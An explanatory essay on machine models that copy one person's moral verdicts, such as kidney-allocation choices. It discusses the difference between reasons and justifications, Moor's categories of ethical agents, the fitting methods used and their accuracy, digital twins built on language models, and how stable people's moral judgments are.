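# Machines that copy a person's moral verdicts without giving reasons

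## What does it mean for a machine to copy someone's moral decisions?

A machine that copies a person's moral decisions is a program that takes in a description of a moral case and outputs the choice that person would make. Its builders collect choices the person has already made, usually between two options that differ in a few facts, and adjust the program until its outputs match, without writing the person's principles into it. Researchers have built such models for self-driving car dilemmas, for distributing donated food and for allocating donor kidneys. The work belongs to machine ethics, the field that studies how machines ought to behave towards people, but it also raises older philosophical questions about what it means to hold a moral standard and to act for a reason.

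Kidney allocation is a good test case because the choice is stark and the relevant facts are few. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed twenty members of the American public and asked them to imagine serving on a hospital committee. Each interviewee saw pairs of patients and chose one from each pair. The patients' profiles listed six things: years of life expected from a transplant, number of dependents, obesity, weekly working hours after the operation, years on the waiting list, and past serious crimes.

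### Ruth and her copy

Suppose now that such a committee makes real decisions, and that one of its members, Ruth, repeatedly chooses which of two patients, A or B, gets a single kidney. A real committee member would probably have less freedom, since in the United States a national body, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, designs the allocation policies. Someone has recorded Ruth's choices and trained a program on them. The program takes two patient profiles and outputs "A" or "B", without a score or an explanation. A copy that outputs only verdicts is a silent copy.

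Researchers have built something close to a machine that copies a person's moral decisions. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) used a dataset in which each of 132 people had decided 40 kidney cases. The researchers gave a language model 20 of a person's decisions as examples and had it predict the other 20 as if it were that person. For comparison, they fitted two simpler programs, a decision tree and a small neural network, to the same 20 examples.

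Ruth is choosing which of two patients should get a kidney. Patient A has three dependents and has waited one year, while Patient B has no dependents and has waited seven. They are otherwise alike, and Ruth picks B. Her *verdict*, a judgment on a particular case without the reasons for it, is that B should get the kidney. The copy also outputs "B", so it has matched her so far.

A *reason* is a consideration that counts for or against an action. B's seven years are a reason to choose B, and A's three dependents remain a reason to choose A even after Ruth has chosen B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes three roles for reasons: they can favour an action, move someone to act, and explain why the person acted. Othello kills Desdemona because he thinks she has been unfaithful. Her supposed infidelity moves him, but his belief in it explains the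 killing, and nothing favours the killing, since she is innocent. Similarly, if B reminded Ruth of her brother and this swayed her without her noticing, the resemblance would explain her choice without favouring B or figuring in her thinking.

The same split separates explanation from justification. An *explanation* is an account of what produced a verdict, whether or not it shows the verdict to be right. A *justification* is the set of reasons offered to show that the verdict is right. The resemblance to her brother explains Ruth's verdict but does not justify it. The hospital's lawyer could write an excellent justification for choosing B while knowing nothing about how Ruth reached her verdict. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) defines a justification as an account of why a decision is good, which need not describe how the decision was actually made.

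Usage varies, however. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) treats explanation as part of justification, because justifying a decision involves giving the main factors behind it and then saying why it was right and just. For Ruth's copy, it is more useful to keep the two separate, because either is possible without the other. An engineer might explain the arithmetic behind every output without being able to justify any of them. A similar distinction appears in European law. According to *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026), guidelines on automated decisions endorsed by the European Data Protection Board call for disclosing both which categories of data were used and why they are pertinent. The engineer's explanation would cover only the categories.

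The remaining term is *moral norm*, a standard that a person accepts as binding and by which their own verdicts can be mistaken. This possibility of being mistaken distinguishes a norm from a tendency. Suppose Ruth holds that a patient who has waited dangerously long should come first. One tired afternoon she picks a father of three over a woman who has been on the list for eight years, and that evening she thinks she got it wrong. If Ruth merely tended to pick people who had waited long, her choice would be an exception to that tendency, and she would have had nothing to get wrong.

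The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart drew this line between a habit and a rule. Shapiro's *What Is the Internal Point of View?* explains that, for Hart, people who accept a rule conform to it, criticise others, and perhaps themselves, for breaking it, treat such criticism as legitimate, and express it in words like "ought" and "wrong". Applying this account to Ruth requires caution, because Hart was describing the rules of a group and she is one person. His notion of acceptance is also thin, since a judge who applies the law only to collect a salary accepts it in Hart's sense. Accepting a moral norm seems unlikely to take less than this, and presumably takes more.

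### Four things a machine might copy

"The machine has copied Ruth" could mean at least four things. The machine may have copied her verdicts, the features of patients she attends to, how she weighs them, or her acceptance of a standard as binding.

A program can match a person's verdicts without relying on the same features she does. Most of the people whom Keswani and colleagues interviewed thought that working hours should play no part in the decision. Suppose Ruth agrees, but the patients she has seen who had waited longest also happened to work the fewest hours. A program that went by working hours alone would then match many of her verdicts using a fact she thinks should not count. It would go wrong when a patient who had waited a long time also had a full-time job.

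A copy can also use the same features as the person but weigh them differently. Several interviewees gave waiting time no importance until it reached about five years. They had learned that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average, and they thought the wait mattered once it became dangerous. Suppose that if just one patient has waited five years or more, Ruth gives that patient the kidney, and if neither has, she gives it to the one with more dependents. Her copy instead gives each patient one point per year of waiting and one per dependent, and picks the higher total. On the pair above, A scores four and B scores seven, so the copy outputs "B" and agrees with Ruth. Now suppose A has one dependent and has waited one year, while B has no dependents and has waited four years. Ruth picks A, because neither patient has reached the dangerous mark and A has someone to support.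 The copy gives A two points and B four, and outputs "B". A record that contained only pairs like the first would never have revealed this difference.

Keswani and colleagues observe that most earlier tests of moral models check whether human and machine reach the same judgment, but not how each reaches it. They think that a match in the process can matter even more. The interviews support them at least in showing that people varied both in the features they used and in how they combined them, so different processes can lead to the same verdict.

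Acceptance is harder to locate in a machine, because it is not another factor in calculating the verdict. Imagine a second program that applies Ruth's five-year rule exactly, using the same features and weighing them as she does. On the evening after a bad verdict, Ruth holds the verdict against herself, but nothing described so far in the program corresponds to that. If a fault changes the program's output one day, the program has departed from Ruth's standard, but it is much less clear whether it has departed from any standard of its own.

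### Reasons missing from the output, or from the process

A silent copy gives no reasons, which can mean two importantly different things.

Suppose the committee votes by secret ballot. Ruth writes "B" on her slip after thinking about B's seven years and A's three dependents, and she could explain her choice to anyone who asked. A colleague tosses a coin and also writes "B". The two slips are identical outputs with no reasons on them, but only Ruth used reasons in the process of deciding. *The Case Against Explainability* draws the same distinction in law, between reason-giving as part of a court's deliberation and reason-giving in the text published with its decision.

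The copy's output lacks reasons by design, but it is harder to say whether its process contains any. In the adding program, B's seven years tipped the total, so a consideration in B's favour helped to produce the "B", as it would not have in a coin toss. On a modest view, that is enough for the process to contain a reason. Many philosophers ask for more. On an influential view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, someone acts for a reason only if they take the consideration to speak for what they are doing. The entry adapts an example from the philosopher Warren Quinn, in which a person turns on a radio out of a brute disposition and sees nothing to be said for it. This person seems not to be acting for a reason at all, and a program that outputs "B" whenever one total exceeds another looks rather like that. The comparison does not settle the matter, since the view has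 opponents, some of whom point out that animals and small children may act for reasons without any notion of what is good about their actions.

It may also be unclear what a machine's verdict depends on. The adding program's arithmetic is visible, but even the builders of a large neural network may be unable to tell whether its verdict depended on waiting time or on something correlated with it.

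The two gaps call for different remedies. If the process contains reasons that the output leaves out, someone can try to recover them, for instance by using a model whose workings people can follow. If the process contains none, any reasons the machine prints beside its verdict are a *rationalisation*, a justification produced after the verdict that played no part in reaching it. A rationalisation might still be a good justification, as the lawyer's was, but it could not be a true account of how the machine arrived at "B".

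### Where the copy stands among ethical machines

In a 2006 paper, James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, introduced a much-cited way of sorting machines into four kinds by their relation to ethics. Moor (2007) restated the four kinds with examples in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*.

An *ethical impact agent* is anything whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not. Examples include a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time and the robot jockeys that ride racing camels in Qatar, which reduce the need for enslaved boys to do it. (Children were common as jockeys because camels run faster under a small, light rider (University of Oxford, 2017).) An *implicit ethical agent* has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety or security, like a cockpit alarm that sounds when the plane nears the ground or a cash machine that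 must pay out the right amount. An *explicit ethical agent* can identify and process ethical information in a variety of situations and work out what to do when principles conflict. Moor had to take his example from fiction, using Isaac Asimov's robots, which consult three laws before they act. A *full ethical agent* makes ethical judgments over a wide range of situations, can often justify them, and has consciousness, free will and intentionality (roughly, mental states that are about something). The standard example is a normal adult human.

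Ruth's copy is plainly an ethical impact agent, since its output may determine whether a patient lives or dies. Nobody has given grounds for thinking it is a full ethical agent. It is harder to say whether it is an implicit or an explicit one. It resembles an implicit agent in that Ruth's values were built into it, but implicit agents respond automatically to fixed situations, and the copy handles pairs of patients that nobody foresaw. Whether it is an explicit agent depends on which of Moor's definitions we use. In 2007 Moor wrote that an explicit agent will have general principles, "or at least act as if it had" them. A copy that keeps matching Ruth on new cases meets that standard, at least for decisions about kidneys. Two years later, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, a version for general readers, Moor left out the qualification and wrote that explicit agents have such principles. To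 apply that standard, we would have to examine how the copy reaches its verdicts. Moor also concedes that the line between implicit and explicit may sometimes be a matter of degree, so perhaps the copy belongs on the border, nearer to one side or the other depending on how it works.

Moor proposed testing a machine's ethical competence either by comparing its decisions with human judgments or by asking it to justify them. He thought asking for justifications was the more convincing test, because people disagree about which decisions are right. A machine that copies Ruth's verdicts without giving reasons cannot take that test. Comparing its verdicts with Ruth's shows whether it copies her accurately, but not whether she is a good judge.

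In *Digital me ontology and ethics*, Kocarev and Koteska (2020) apply the scale to machine models of individual people. They describe a series of increasingly complete models of one person, each with all the properties of the one before. The series starts from raw data and approaches the person as a limit that no model can reach. The early models are impact or implicit agents, the later ones are explicit agents, and past some threshold a model becomes a full ethical agent "to-a-limited-extent". Kocarev and Koteska assume that this threshold exists and do not argue for it. Ruth's copy would come early in any such series because it models only one narrow part of her.

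Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) make a more basic complaint in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, which is that Moor never defines a moral agent. One can doubt whether an autopilot is an agent of any kind. His scale sorts machines by what they do with ethical considerations, so placing a machine on it does not establish that the machine is a moral agent.

### Why anyone would build one

The most obvious reason to copy Ruth's moral decisions is to delegate them, since she can't sit on every committee. Keswani and colleagues report that proponents claim gains in efficiency and scale, and some relief from the limits of human thinking. A copy trained on decisions Ruth made when she was clear-headed might spare patients the worse ones she makes when she is tired. A copy can also serve as an adviser if Ruth makes her own choice first, compares it with the letter on the screen, and thinks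 again if the two differ. It might also help when people can no longer decide for themselves. If Ruth had a stroke and her family had to decide on her treatment, they might ask what she would have chosen, a standard that lawyers call *substituted judgment*. A program trained on her past choices about medical care would look like useful evidence.

People seem to want such help, but with conditions. Thirteen of the twenty interviewees thought AI could be useful in kidney allocation, and seventeen wanted caution and substantial human oversight. Moor gives one reason not to hand over a decision even to a machine that decides well. A machine might be competent to choose a woman's next meal, but she could still reasonably prefer to choose it herself.

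How we should view Ruth's copy depends on two questions. The first is whether it is a moral agent, a being whose actions can be right or wrong and who might have to answer for them, or only an instrument through which Ruth or the hospital acts. The second is what people lose when the verdict comes without a justification, both those who rely on it and the patient who does not get the kidney. The second question matters even if the copy is not a moral agent, because Patient A will want to know why B came first, whatever produced the letter.

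## How is a machine trained to copy one person's verdicts, and how well does it match?

The simplest way to copy Ruth's verdicts is to assume that she adds up considerations for each patient. A program can describe each patient by a few features, multiply each feature by a number for how much it matters to her, and add the results into a score. It then uses the difference between two patients' scores to calculate the probability that she picks one over the other. Statisticians call this logistic regression. It is old and crude, but still hard to outperform on choices as simple as Ruth's.

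### From choices to weights

Suppose that two patients have waited equally long and that their profiles list three facts: the number of dependents, the years of life expected from a transplant, and whether the patient used to drink heavily. Ruth's weights are 0.8 for each dependent, 0.1 for each year of life and −1.0 for past heavy drinking. Patient A has two dependents, would gain ten years and never drank heavily, so A's score, uA, is 2 × 0.8 + 10 × 0.1 = 2.6. Patient B has no dependents, would gain twenty years and used to drink heavily, so uB is 20 × 0.1 − 1.0 = 1.0. The probability that Ruth picks A is

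p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(uA − uB)))

where exp is the exponential function. The gap here is 1.6, which makes p about 0.83. Equal scores would give exactly 0.5, and as A's lead grows, p climbs towards 1 without reaching it. A silent copy prints "A" whenever p is above 0.5, so its output is the same whether p is 0.83 or 0.51.

The weights work as exchange rates. For Ruth, one dependent is worth eight years of life, and past drinking offsets ten. She may never have thought in these terms, so the builders infer the rates from her choices rather than asking her for them.

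To do this, they look for the weights that make her recorded choices most probable. Suppose Ruth picked A from the pair above. The weights given there assigned that choice a probability of 0.83. If the weight on dependents were 0.2 instead of 0.8, A would score 1.4, the gap would shrink to 0.4, and the probability of her choice would fall to 0.60. Her choice is therefore evidence for the larger weight. If she had picked B, the larger weight would have given her choice a probability of 0.17 and the smaller one 0.40, so her choice would have been evidence for the smaller weight. The program makes this calculation for every recorded pair, multiplies the probabilities together, and adjusts the weights until the product is as large as possible.

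The overall size of the weights matters as well as their ratios. If the builders doubled all three, every verdict would stay the same, but the probability of A in the example would rise from 0.83 to 0.96. The weights are larger for someone whose choices follow the listed features closely than for someone who often goes against them, perhaps because she wavers or cares about something the profiles leave out.

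The usual test is to fit a model's weights on some of a person's choices and predict the rest. In *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) did this separately for 55 people, 15 in one study and 40 in another, who had chosen between kidney patients presented in pairs. They fitted each model on 70% of a person's choices. On the remaining 30%, plain logistic regression was right about 90% of the time in the first study and 89% in the second.

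Those copies were trained on choices from Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, who asked people online for sixty choices a session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks, and dropped anyone who gave fewer than 300.

### When the person does not add things up

The adding program described earlier is a weighted sum of this kind, and it went wrong because Ruth ignores the wait until it reaches five years. A weighted sum can reproduce her rule if the builders replace "years waited" with the yes-or-no fact "has waited five years or more". If a yes then scores ten points and each dependent scores one, the program agrees with Ruth on both of the earlier pairs. But the builders would have to know about her threshold before choosing the features, and they may have only her verdicts to work from.

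Cousins and colleagues try to recover such thresholds from the choices themselves. Their model first transforms each feature using a rule fitted to the person. The rule might cut the feature at a threshold, flatten it at the high end or ignore it, and it can also depend on the value of another feature. The model then adds up the transformed features and compares the totals, as logistic regression does.

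The researchers tested the two-stage model on an invented decision-maker whose rule they had written. It gave a point to the patient who would gain more years of life, a point to any patient with dependents and a point to any patient who had waited more than six years, then added random noise. The two-stage model recovered the jumps in score at the first dependent and after six years of waiting, neither of which is easy to see in the logistic model. But it was only slightly more accurate, at 76% compared with 74% for logistic regression.

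The same thing happened with a real participant, whom Cousins and colleagues label P4. According to the two-stage model, P4 cared most about dependents and drinking and hardly at all about past crimes. Having one dependent rather than none mattered far more to P4 than having two rather than one, and years of life counted only for patients with no dependents. Logistic regression also found that dependents and drinking mattered and crimes didn't, but it missed the other two patterns. It still predicted 76% of P4's held-out choices, compared with 78% for the two-stage model. Averaged over all participants, the two-stage model scored 90% in both studies, the same as logistic regression in the first and one point higher in the second.

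A hospital that chose between these two copies of P4 by accuracy alone would have almost no reason to prefer the one that found the thresholds. P4 may not actually use those thresholds, and Cousins and colleagues acknowledge that real users still need to check what their models seem to reveal. They also suggest that such a model may describe how someone like Ruth would like to decide better than it describes how she does decide. The model assumes, for instance, that a person's choice never depends on which patient comes first on the screen, and people sometimes break assumptions like this one.

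In *Individual ethics and dispositions in the digital world*, Donati, Gozzano and colleagues (2026) ask people something about their reasons as well as their choices. They want to equip software assistants to act for a user in small everyday matters, such as whether to turn the thermostat down to save energy or offer an earlier appointment to a man in a wheelchair. They describe a person's ethics as a set of *dispositions*, tendencies that show only in the right circumstances, as a glass's fragility shows only when something strikes it.

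They start with an existing questionnaire of thirteen scenarios. In one, a post office's queue-ticket machine has broken down and a clerk is writing numbers by hand. The user, who is about to leave, must say whether they would stop to help. In another, the gate of a private park is open, nobody is around, and the trees are full of ripe fruit. The user says whether they would act, then justifies the answer by rating four considerations from 1 to 5. The software would look for patterns across the answers and turn those patterns into rules about what this user tends to do in a given type of situation.

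The ratings could distinguish people who give the same verdict. Two users might both leave the fruit on the tree but give quite different ratings, and an assistant that knew this might expect their verdicts to differ when the details change. Still, a rating on a fixed scale is a limited justification, and Donati and colleagues suspect that four considerations may be too coarse. They also note that the questionnaire gives no criterion for when someone's answers are consistent enough to count as a disposition. Their work is a formal model, not an experiment, so it has no figure to compare with the 90% for kidneys.

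### Borrowing from the group

Few people will make 300 choices to train a machine to copy their verdicts. One way to train it with fewer is to start from other people's choices.

Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, modelled people's answers on the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decide whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. A session consists of thirteen scenarios. Kim and colleagues broke the site's characters down into eighteen more abstract features, so that an elderly woman, for example, counts towards both "old" and "female". They then scored each outcome with a weighted sum and turned the difference between the two scores into a probability with the same formula as in Ruth's case. But they wanted to fit each visitor's weights on only eight answers, which are too few to determine eighteen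 weights.

They therefore assumed that the weights of people in a group follow a bell curve around the group's average, and estimated the average, the spread and the individual weights together. A visitor who has not answered anything yet gets the average weights. Each answer then pulls the visitor's weights away from the average, weakly at first and more strongly as answers accumulate. The method also uses links between weights. If people who put a high value on infants tend to put a high value on pregnant women too, one answer about an infant shifts both weights, even if the visitor has never seen a scenario with a pregnant woman.

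To test the method, Kim and colleagues took samples of between 4 and 128 visitors, fitted the model on each person's first eight answers and predicted the other five. They report that it predicted more accurately than both a model that used one set of weights for everybody and one that fitted each person separately. Accuracy also kept rising as they added people to the sample, although each person still supplied only eight answers, because the model used what it learned about other people to predict each individual.

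Kim and colleagues also found some evidence that the model's probabilities reflect how hard a scenario is to judge. The 1,727 American visitors tended to take longer over a scenario when the model's probability was near 0.5. If that holds for Ruth, a silent copy discards a rough guide to which cases she would find hard.

Wiedeman, Wang and Kruger (2020), in *Modeling of moral decisions with deep learning*, asked whether a neural network could do the same job without assuming a bell curve. They tested it on simulated participants, each with a set of moral weights that the formula above turned into choices. The experiment therefore cannot show whether people decide this way, but its advantage is that the experimenters knew everyone's true weights.

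They trained the network on eight answers from each of up to 2,000 simulated participants and tested it on 1,000 new ones. At first they also fine-tuned it for each new participant by briefly training it further on eight of that participant's answers. This didn't improve the results significantly, so they dropped the step. The finished network gave the same answer to a given scenario for every participant.

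When the weights in the simulated population were skewed rather than bell-shaped, the network predicted individuals' choices better than a model of Kim's type, even though it had no information about the person and the Kim-type model had each person's eight answers and the exact group average. A third model, which used only a person's eight answers, did worse than the Kim-type model in every comparison. Wiedeman and colleagues expect personal data to matter more in populations whose members differ more, which seems right. But when a program has only a short record of Ruth's verdicts, it can predict her well by copying mainly the people around her.

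### What a high score can hide

Suppose 80% of people would give the kidney to A rather than B. A program that always outputs "A" for this pair will be right about 80% of people without having any information about them as individuals, and it will be wrong about everyone who would choose B.

The same holds for one person over many cases. Suppose Ruth decides 100 pairs and sides with the majority of her committee in 80 of them. A program that always outputs the majority's choice matches her 80% of the time. A second program matches her in 70 of those 80 pairs and in 10 of the 20 where she disagrees with the majority. It also scores 80%, but only the second program has learned something about Ruth. To tell the two apart, we need to know the population average's score and how each program does on the pairs where Ruth disagrees with the majority.

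This affects how we should read the 90% for kidneys, because some of the pairs that Boerstler and colleagues used were very easy. In one, the first patient would gain 20 years of life, had two elderly dependents and had waited five years, while the second would gain 5 years, had no dependents and had waited three. People chose the first patient 99.2% of the time, so a program with no data about the person choosing would almost never get this pair wrong. People split 53 to 47 on another pair, in which one patient would gain 10 years, had one dependent and had waited five years, while the other would gain 20 years, had no dependents and had waited three. Across the three pairs that the researchers had picked in the second study to be controversial, the majority's share ranged from 53% to 72%.

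Most of the pairs in each session were random combinations of features, which presumably fell somewhere between these extremes. Nobody can work out from the published examples what the population average would have scored on the whole set. In their main results, Cousins and colleagues compare their model with ten others, but they fitted every one of them to the same individual's choices. None used the choices of everybody else. The 90% is good evidence that a program can predict a person's kidney choices. How much of the match is personal remains open. (A copy cannot be expected to reach 100% in any case, since people do not always give the same answer twice.)

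In *When Proxy Agents Disagree, Do Humans Mirror?*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 200 people each answer yes or no to 300 everyday moral dilemmas written in prose. They trained BERT, a language model that is small by current standards, on the answers of 120 participants to model the group. They then made a copy of each individual by fine-tuning the group model on about 200 of that person's answers.

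On individuals' held-out answers, the group model was right 60.2% of the time and the personal copies 63.4%, where a coin toss would have scored about 50%. Personal training closed about 8% of the gap between the group model and a perfect score. A caption in the same paper puts the average gain lower, at 2%. The copies did better than the group model on the dilemmas that divided people most, and slightly worse on the others. One would expect personal information to help most on divisive dilemmas, since it can add little when nearly everyone gives the same answer.

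Logistic regression's 90% and the language model's 63% come from different tasks, so they don't show which method copies people better. Every kidney pair uses the same four or five features, but the dilemmas range over family, work and public life. A person's answer about loyalty to a friend may reveal little about how they would handle a dispute at the office.

Deng and colleagues also tested more directly for personal information. For each pair of people, they selected dilemmas on which the two people's copies gave opposite answers, then asked both people to judge them. A population average cannot distinguish the two people, because it gives both the same answer. The two people disagreed in 43% of these trials, compared with 37% when a model without fine-tuning selected the dilemmas. When they disagreed, each person took the side their own copy had predicted in 77% of cases, compared with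 48% for the untuned model, which is about chance.

So the copies had captured something that distinguished one person from another. They also exaggerated the differences, since in more than half the trials the two people agreed even though their copies had disagreed. Deng and colleagues warn that anyone who holds such copies could use them to choose the questions most likely to set people against each other.

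### Language models that answer as a person

Researchers can also give a large language model a description of Ruth and ask it to answer as she would, without retraining it on her choices. They call the result a *digital twin*. In principle, it can answer questions of any kind.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, ran the largest public test so far. They made a "digital twin" of each participant by giving a language model that person's earlier answers to more than 500 questions on topics such as personality, cognitive ability and economic preferences. They then ran 19 new studies, with 164 outcomes in all, on both the participants and their twins. The studies covered topics including fairness, politics, privacy and luxury goods, so only part of the test concerned moral judgment.

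To measure accuracy, the researchers divided the gap between the twin's answer and the person's by the range of the scale, then subtracted the result from one. If the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 0.833. They also calculated the correlation between people's and twins' answers on each outcome, which shows whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins that did the same. They compared the full twins with models that had less information.

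| What the model had to go on | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts, such as age, sex and political party | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, with no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The full twins' accuracy of 75% was only 12 percentage points above the 63% that random answers get. They beat the model that had no personal information by little more than one percentage point, and their lead over the version that had only demographic facts was too small to distinguish from chance. In an earlier test, twins built from the same 500 answers had an accuracy of 72%, or 88% of the rate at which people reproduced their own answers, but that test did not include a demographic version for comparison.

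The twins do better when measured by correlation. The long record helped the model predict who would answer higher than whom, and it helped more than demographics did. But a correlation of 0.2 is weak, and Peng and colleagues also found that the twins' answers varied less than people's do. For most purposes, a twin of Ruth built this way would be close to a twin of any American of her age, sex, education and politics.

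This result is much more relevant to using Ruth's kidney copy for other questions, such as what treatment she would want for herself, than to its current use. The twins had to answer new kinds of question from a record about other things, whereas the kidney copy predicts more choices of the kind it was trained on.

Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, examined which people a twin copies poorly when it falls back on the average. They studied personality, not morals. They gave four language models the Facebook posts of 125 people and had the models fill in a 60-item personality questionnaire as each person would. They then compared the resulting trait scores with each person's real scores. As baselines, they used scores drawn from a large earlier survey of the public and the same models' answers without any posts.

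An average error can make a model look more accurate than it is. On openness to experience, which the questionnaire scores from 1 to 5, GPT-4's scores were off by 0.50 on average when it had read a person's posts. Scores drawn from the survey were off by 0.68, but two smaller models that had read no posts were off by only 0.47, so beating the survey scores doesn't show that GPT-4 learned anything from the posts. Most people in the sample scored high on openness, and a model that gives everyone a high score will be roughly right about them. When Di Cursi and colleagues split the sample up, GPT-4 was off by about 0.2 for the most open quarter and by about 1.1 for the least open quarter, where it did worse than the survey baseline.

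If moral copies behave in the same way, they will fail people with unusual views, for whom a personal copy would make the most difference, since someone who always votes with the majority hardly needs one. The study used GPT-4 and three small open models, all well behind the current generation. Newer models may do better, but their accuracy for people at the extremes would still need to be checked separately.

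All these tests assume that a reliable population average is available for comparison. Matthew Grizzard of Ohio State University and his colleagues tested whether a chatbot could supply one. They compared ratings from two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4o, with the average ratings that 940 people gave to 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that the models' ratings correlated highly with people's but differed clearly from them in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral actions as better than people did, and bad actions as worse.

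A model's ratings can correlate highly with people's and still be far from them, because a correlation ignores the size of the gap between the two. If people rate three actions 3, 4 and 5, and a model rates them 1, 4 and 7, the correlation is perfect although the model is wrong about two of the three. Across the 60 situations, one model also gave only 9 different ratings and the other 16, while the human averages took 57 different values. Scores this coarse are a particular problem for choices like Ruth's, because a model may give the same score to two options when people clearly rank one above the other.

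Both of Grizzard's models are now old, and his result may not hold for their successors. Even so, the safest baseline for Ruth's copy would come from her colleagues. If the other committee members decided the same pairs, the hospital could take the pairs where Ruth voted against her colleagues and count how often the copy's verdict matched hers.

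## Is a person's moral judgment fixed enough to copy?

Counting how often a copy matches Ruth assumes that she would judge each pair the same way every time. If she saw the same two patients again next week, she might choose the other one. Psychologists routinely check whether people answer a questionnaire consistently by giving it to them twice, but researchers who model moral choices usually ask only once.

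### How often people reverse themselves

Boerstler and colleagues, whose participants supplied the choices behind the 90% figure for kidneys, designed their sessions to test whether people's moral judgments stay the same. Each session had sixty pairs of patients, six of which appeared in every session. The researchers swapped the patients from left to right and shuffled the order of the facts so that people would be less likely to recognise the repeated pairs. They expected three of the six to be easy and three to be controversial. They recruited 30 people for a first study and 82 for a second, but many dropped out, which left 19 and 52 to analyse.

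Stability here means the share of a person's answers to a pair that favored the patient they chose more often. Someone who picks A eight times out of ten is 80% stable, and nobody can score below 50%. In the second study, people were about 99% stable on the easy pairs and 86% to 88% stable on the controversial ones. On a given controversial pair, many people chose the same patient every time, while a few scored below 60%. Only five of the 52 participants were fully consistent on all six pairs.

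People were least stable on close calls. When the researchers scored the patients using a weighted sum fitted to each person's choices, the closer the two patients' scores were, the more often the person switched between them. The number of facts on which the patients differed seemed to matter much less, since people were 99% stable on one easy pair that differed on all five. Haste doesn't seem to explain the reversals, since on one controversial pair people took an average of 13.7 seconds when they went against their usual choice and 9.1 seconds when they stuck to it.

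Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and used it to decide every possible pair. In the second study, two models of the same person from different sessions agreed on about 80% of pairs. Some of the disagreement arises because sixty choices are too few to fit a precise model. To estimate how much, the researchers invented a decision-maker that always followed one fixed rule. Models fitted to its separate sessions agreed on 89% of pairs. Models of two different people agreed on 73%, so people seemed to resemble their earlier selves only slightly more than a stranger. The comparison probably understates how consistent people are, because the researchers fitted the models of different people on all of each person's sessions, which would have made those models less noisy.

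In a later, larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?*, the same research group (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) analysed 404 people who had completed at least three of five sessions, with eight facts about each patient. On average, people changed their answers to a repeated pair 6% to 20% of the time, and did so more often when the pair involved more trade-offs. More than 1,400 people had started, and those who stayed were presumably more conscientious than those who left, so the true rate may be higher. In both studies, members of the public decided imaginary cases. Someone like Ruth, who has done this for years and has to face her colleagues afterwards, could well be more consistent.

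### What 85% agreement can show

Suppose the hospital shows Ruth the same hundred pairs in March and in April, and she gives the same verdict on 85 of them. Her copy, tested against her April verdicts, also gets 85 right. The copy therefore predicts her April verdicts as well as her March verdicts do. Whether a copy could do better depends on how her reversals are spread across the pairs.

Ruth might be completely firm on 70 pairs and decide the other 30 as if by coin toss. Asked again, she would give the same verdict on those 70 and, by luck, on about 15 of the rest. A copy that had learned all her firm verdicts would also match her on about 85 pairs, and no copy could be expected to do better.

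Alternatively, she might lean one way on every pair and give her usual answer 92% of the time. She would then give the same verdict twice with probability 0.92² + 0.08², which is again about 0.85. But a copy that always gave her usual answer would match her 92% of the time, so one that scored 85% would give the opposite of her usual answer on about eight pairs in a hundred.

So the same 85% could come from a copy that has learned all it can from her verdicts, or from one that regularly contradicts her. Nor does the figure show that the copy's answers vary on the same pairs as hers. To find out more, the hospital would have to ask her about the same pairs several times. If she has given the same answer to a pair five times and the copy gives the other, the copy has very probably got her wrong. If she has split three to two, the hospital can learn almost nothing from a match or a mismatch.

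The same arithmetic applies to Boerstler and colleagues' scores, which measure how often people give their usual answer, not how often they repeat their previous one. Someone who gives their usual answer 86% of the time, independently on each occasion, will give the same answer twice in a row only about 76% of the time.

### How people describe their own deciding

The interviews by Keswani and colleagues give some idea of where the reversals come from. The interviewers showed all twenty interviewees two of the controversial pairs from the stability study and asked them to explain their choices. They split 14 to 6 on one pair and 12 to 8 on the other.

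Almost everyone named age as relevant without prompting, and almost everyone ruled out race, gender and religion. They disagreed about past drinking and past crimes, and people who agreed that a fact mattered could have different reasons for thinking so. Some took heavy drinking as a sign that the patient might not look after a new kidney. Others thought patients should be held responsible for what they had done to their health. These two groups would give the same verdict on many pairs of patients but disagree about a patient who had been sober for ten years.

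Half the interviewees used thresholds or otherwise departed from counting each extra year or child equally. One considered only whether a patient had dependents, not how many, because losing a parent seemed enormous to them whether it happened to one child or two. Another put years of life first and looked at dependents only if the years were close. Two others thought dependents mattered only if they were young, or if the patient was. A fixed weighted sum cannot express rules like the last two, because it gives a feature the same weight whatever the other features are. It did suit some people, including one who counted three points in favour of one patient and two in favour of the other, then checked that the most important points were on the winning side. Many said that assigning weights best described what they did, but they could say only which features weighed more, not by how much.

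People who follow rules like these could reverse their choices without changing the rule. If someone who looks at years of life first counts a five-year gap as "close" on Monday but not on Thursday, they will choose differently on the two days and may feel that they decided the same way both times.

Four of the twenty interviewees changed their minds as they talked about whether a feature was relevant. One said working hours shouldn't count, then found themselves using them as a sign of how well the patient would live after the operation. Six were unsure of their judgments, and some of these six said more information might change their minds. One chose the patient with a dependent and added, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision."

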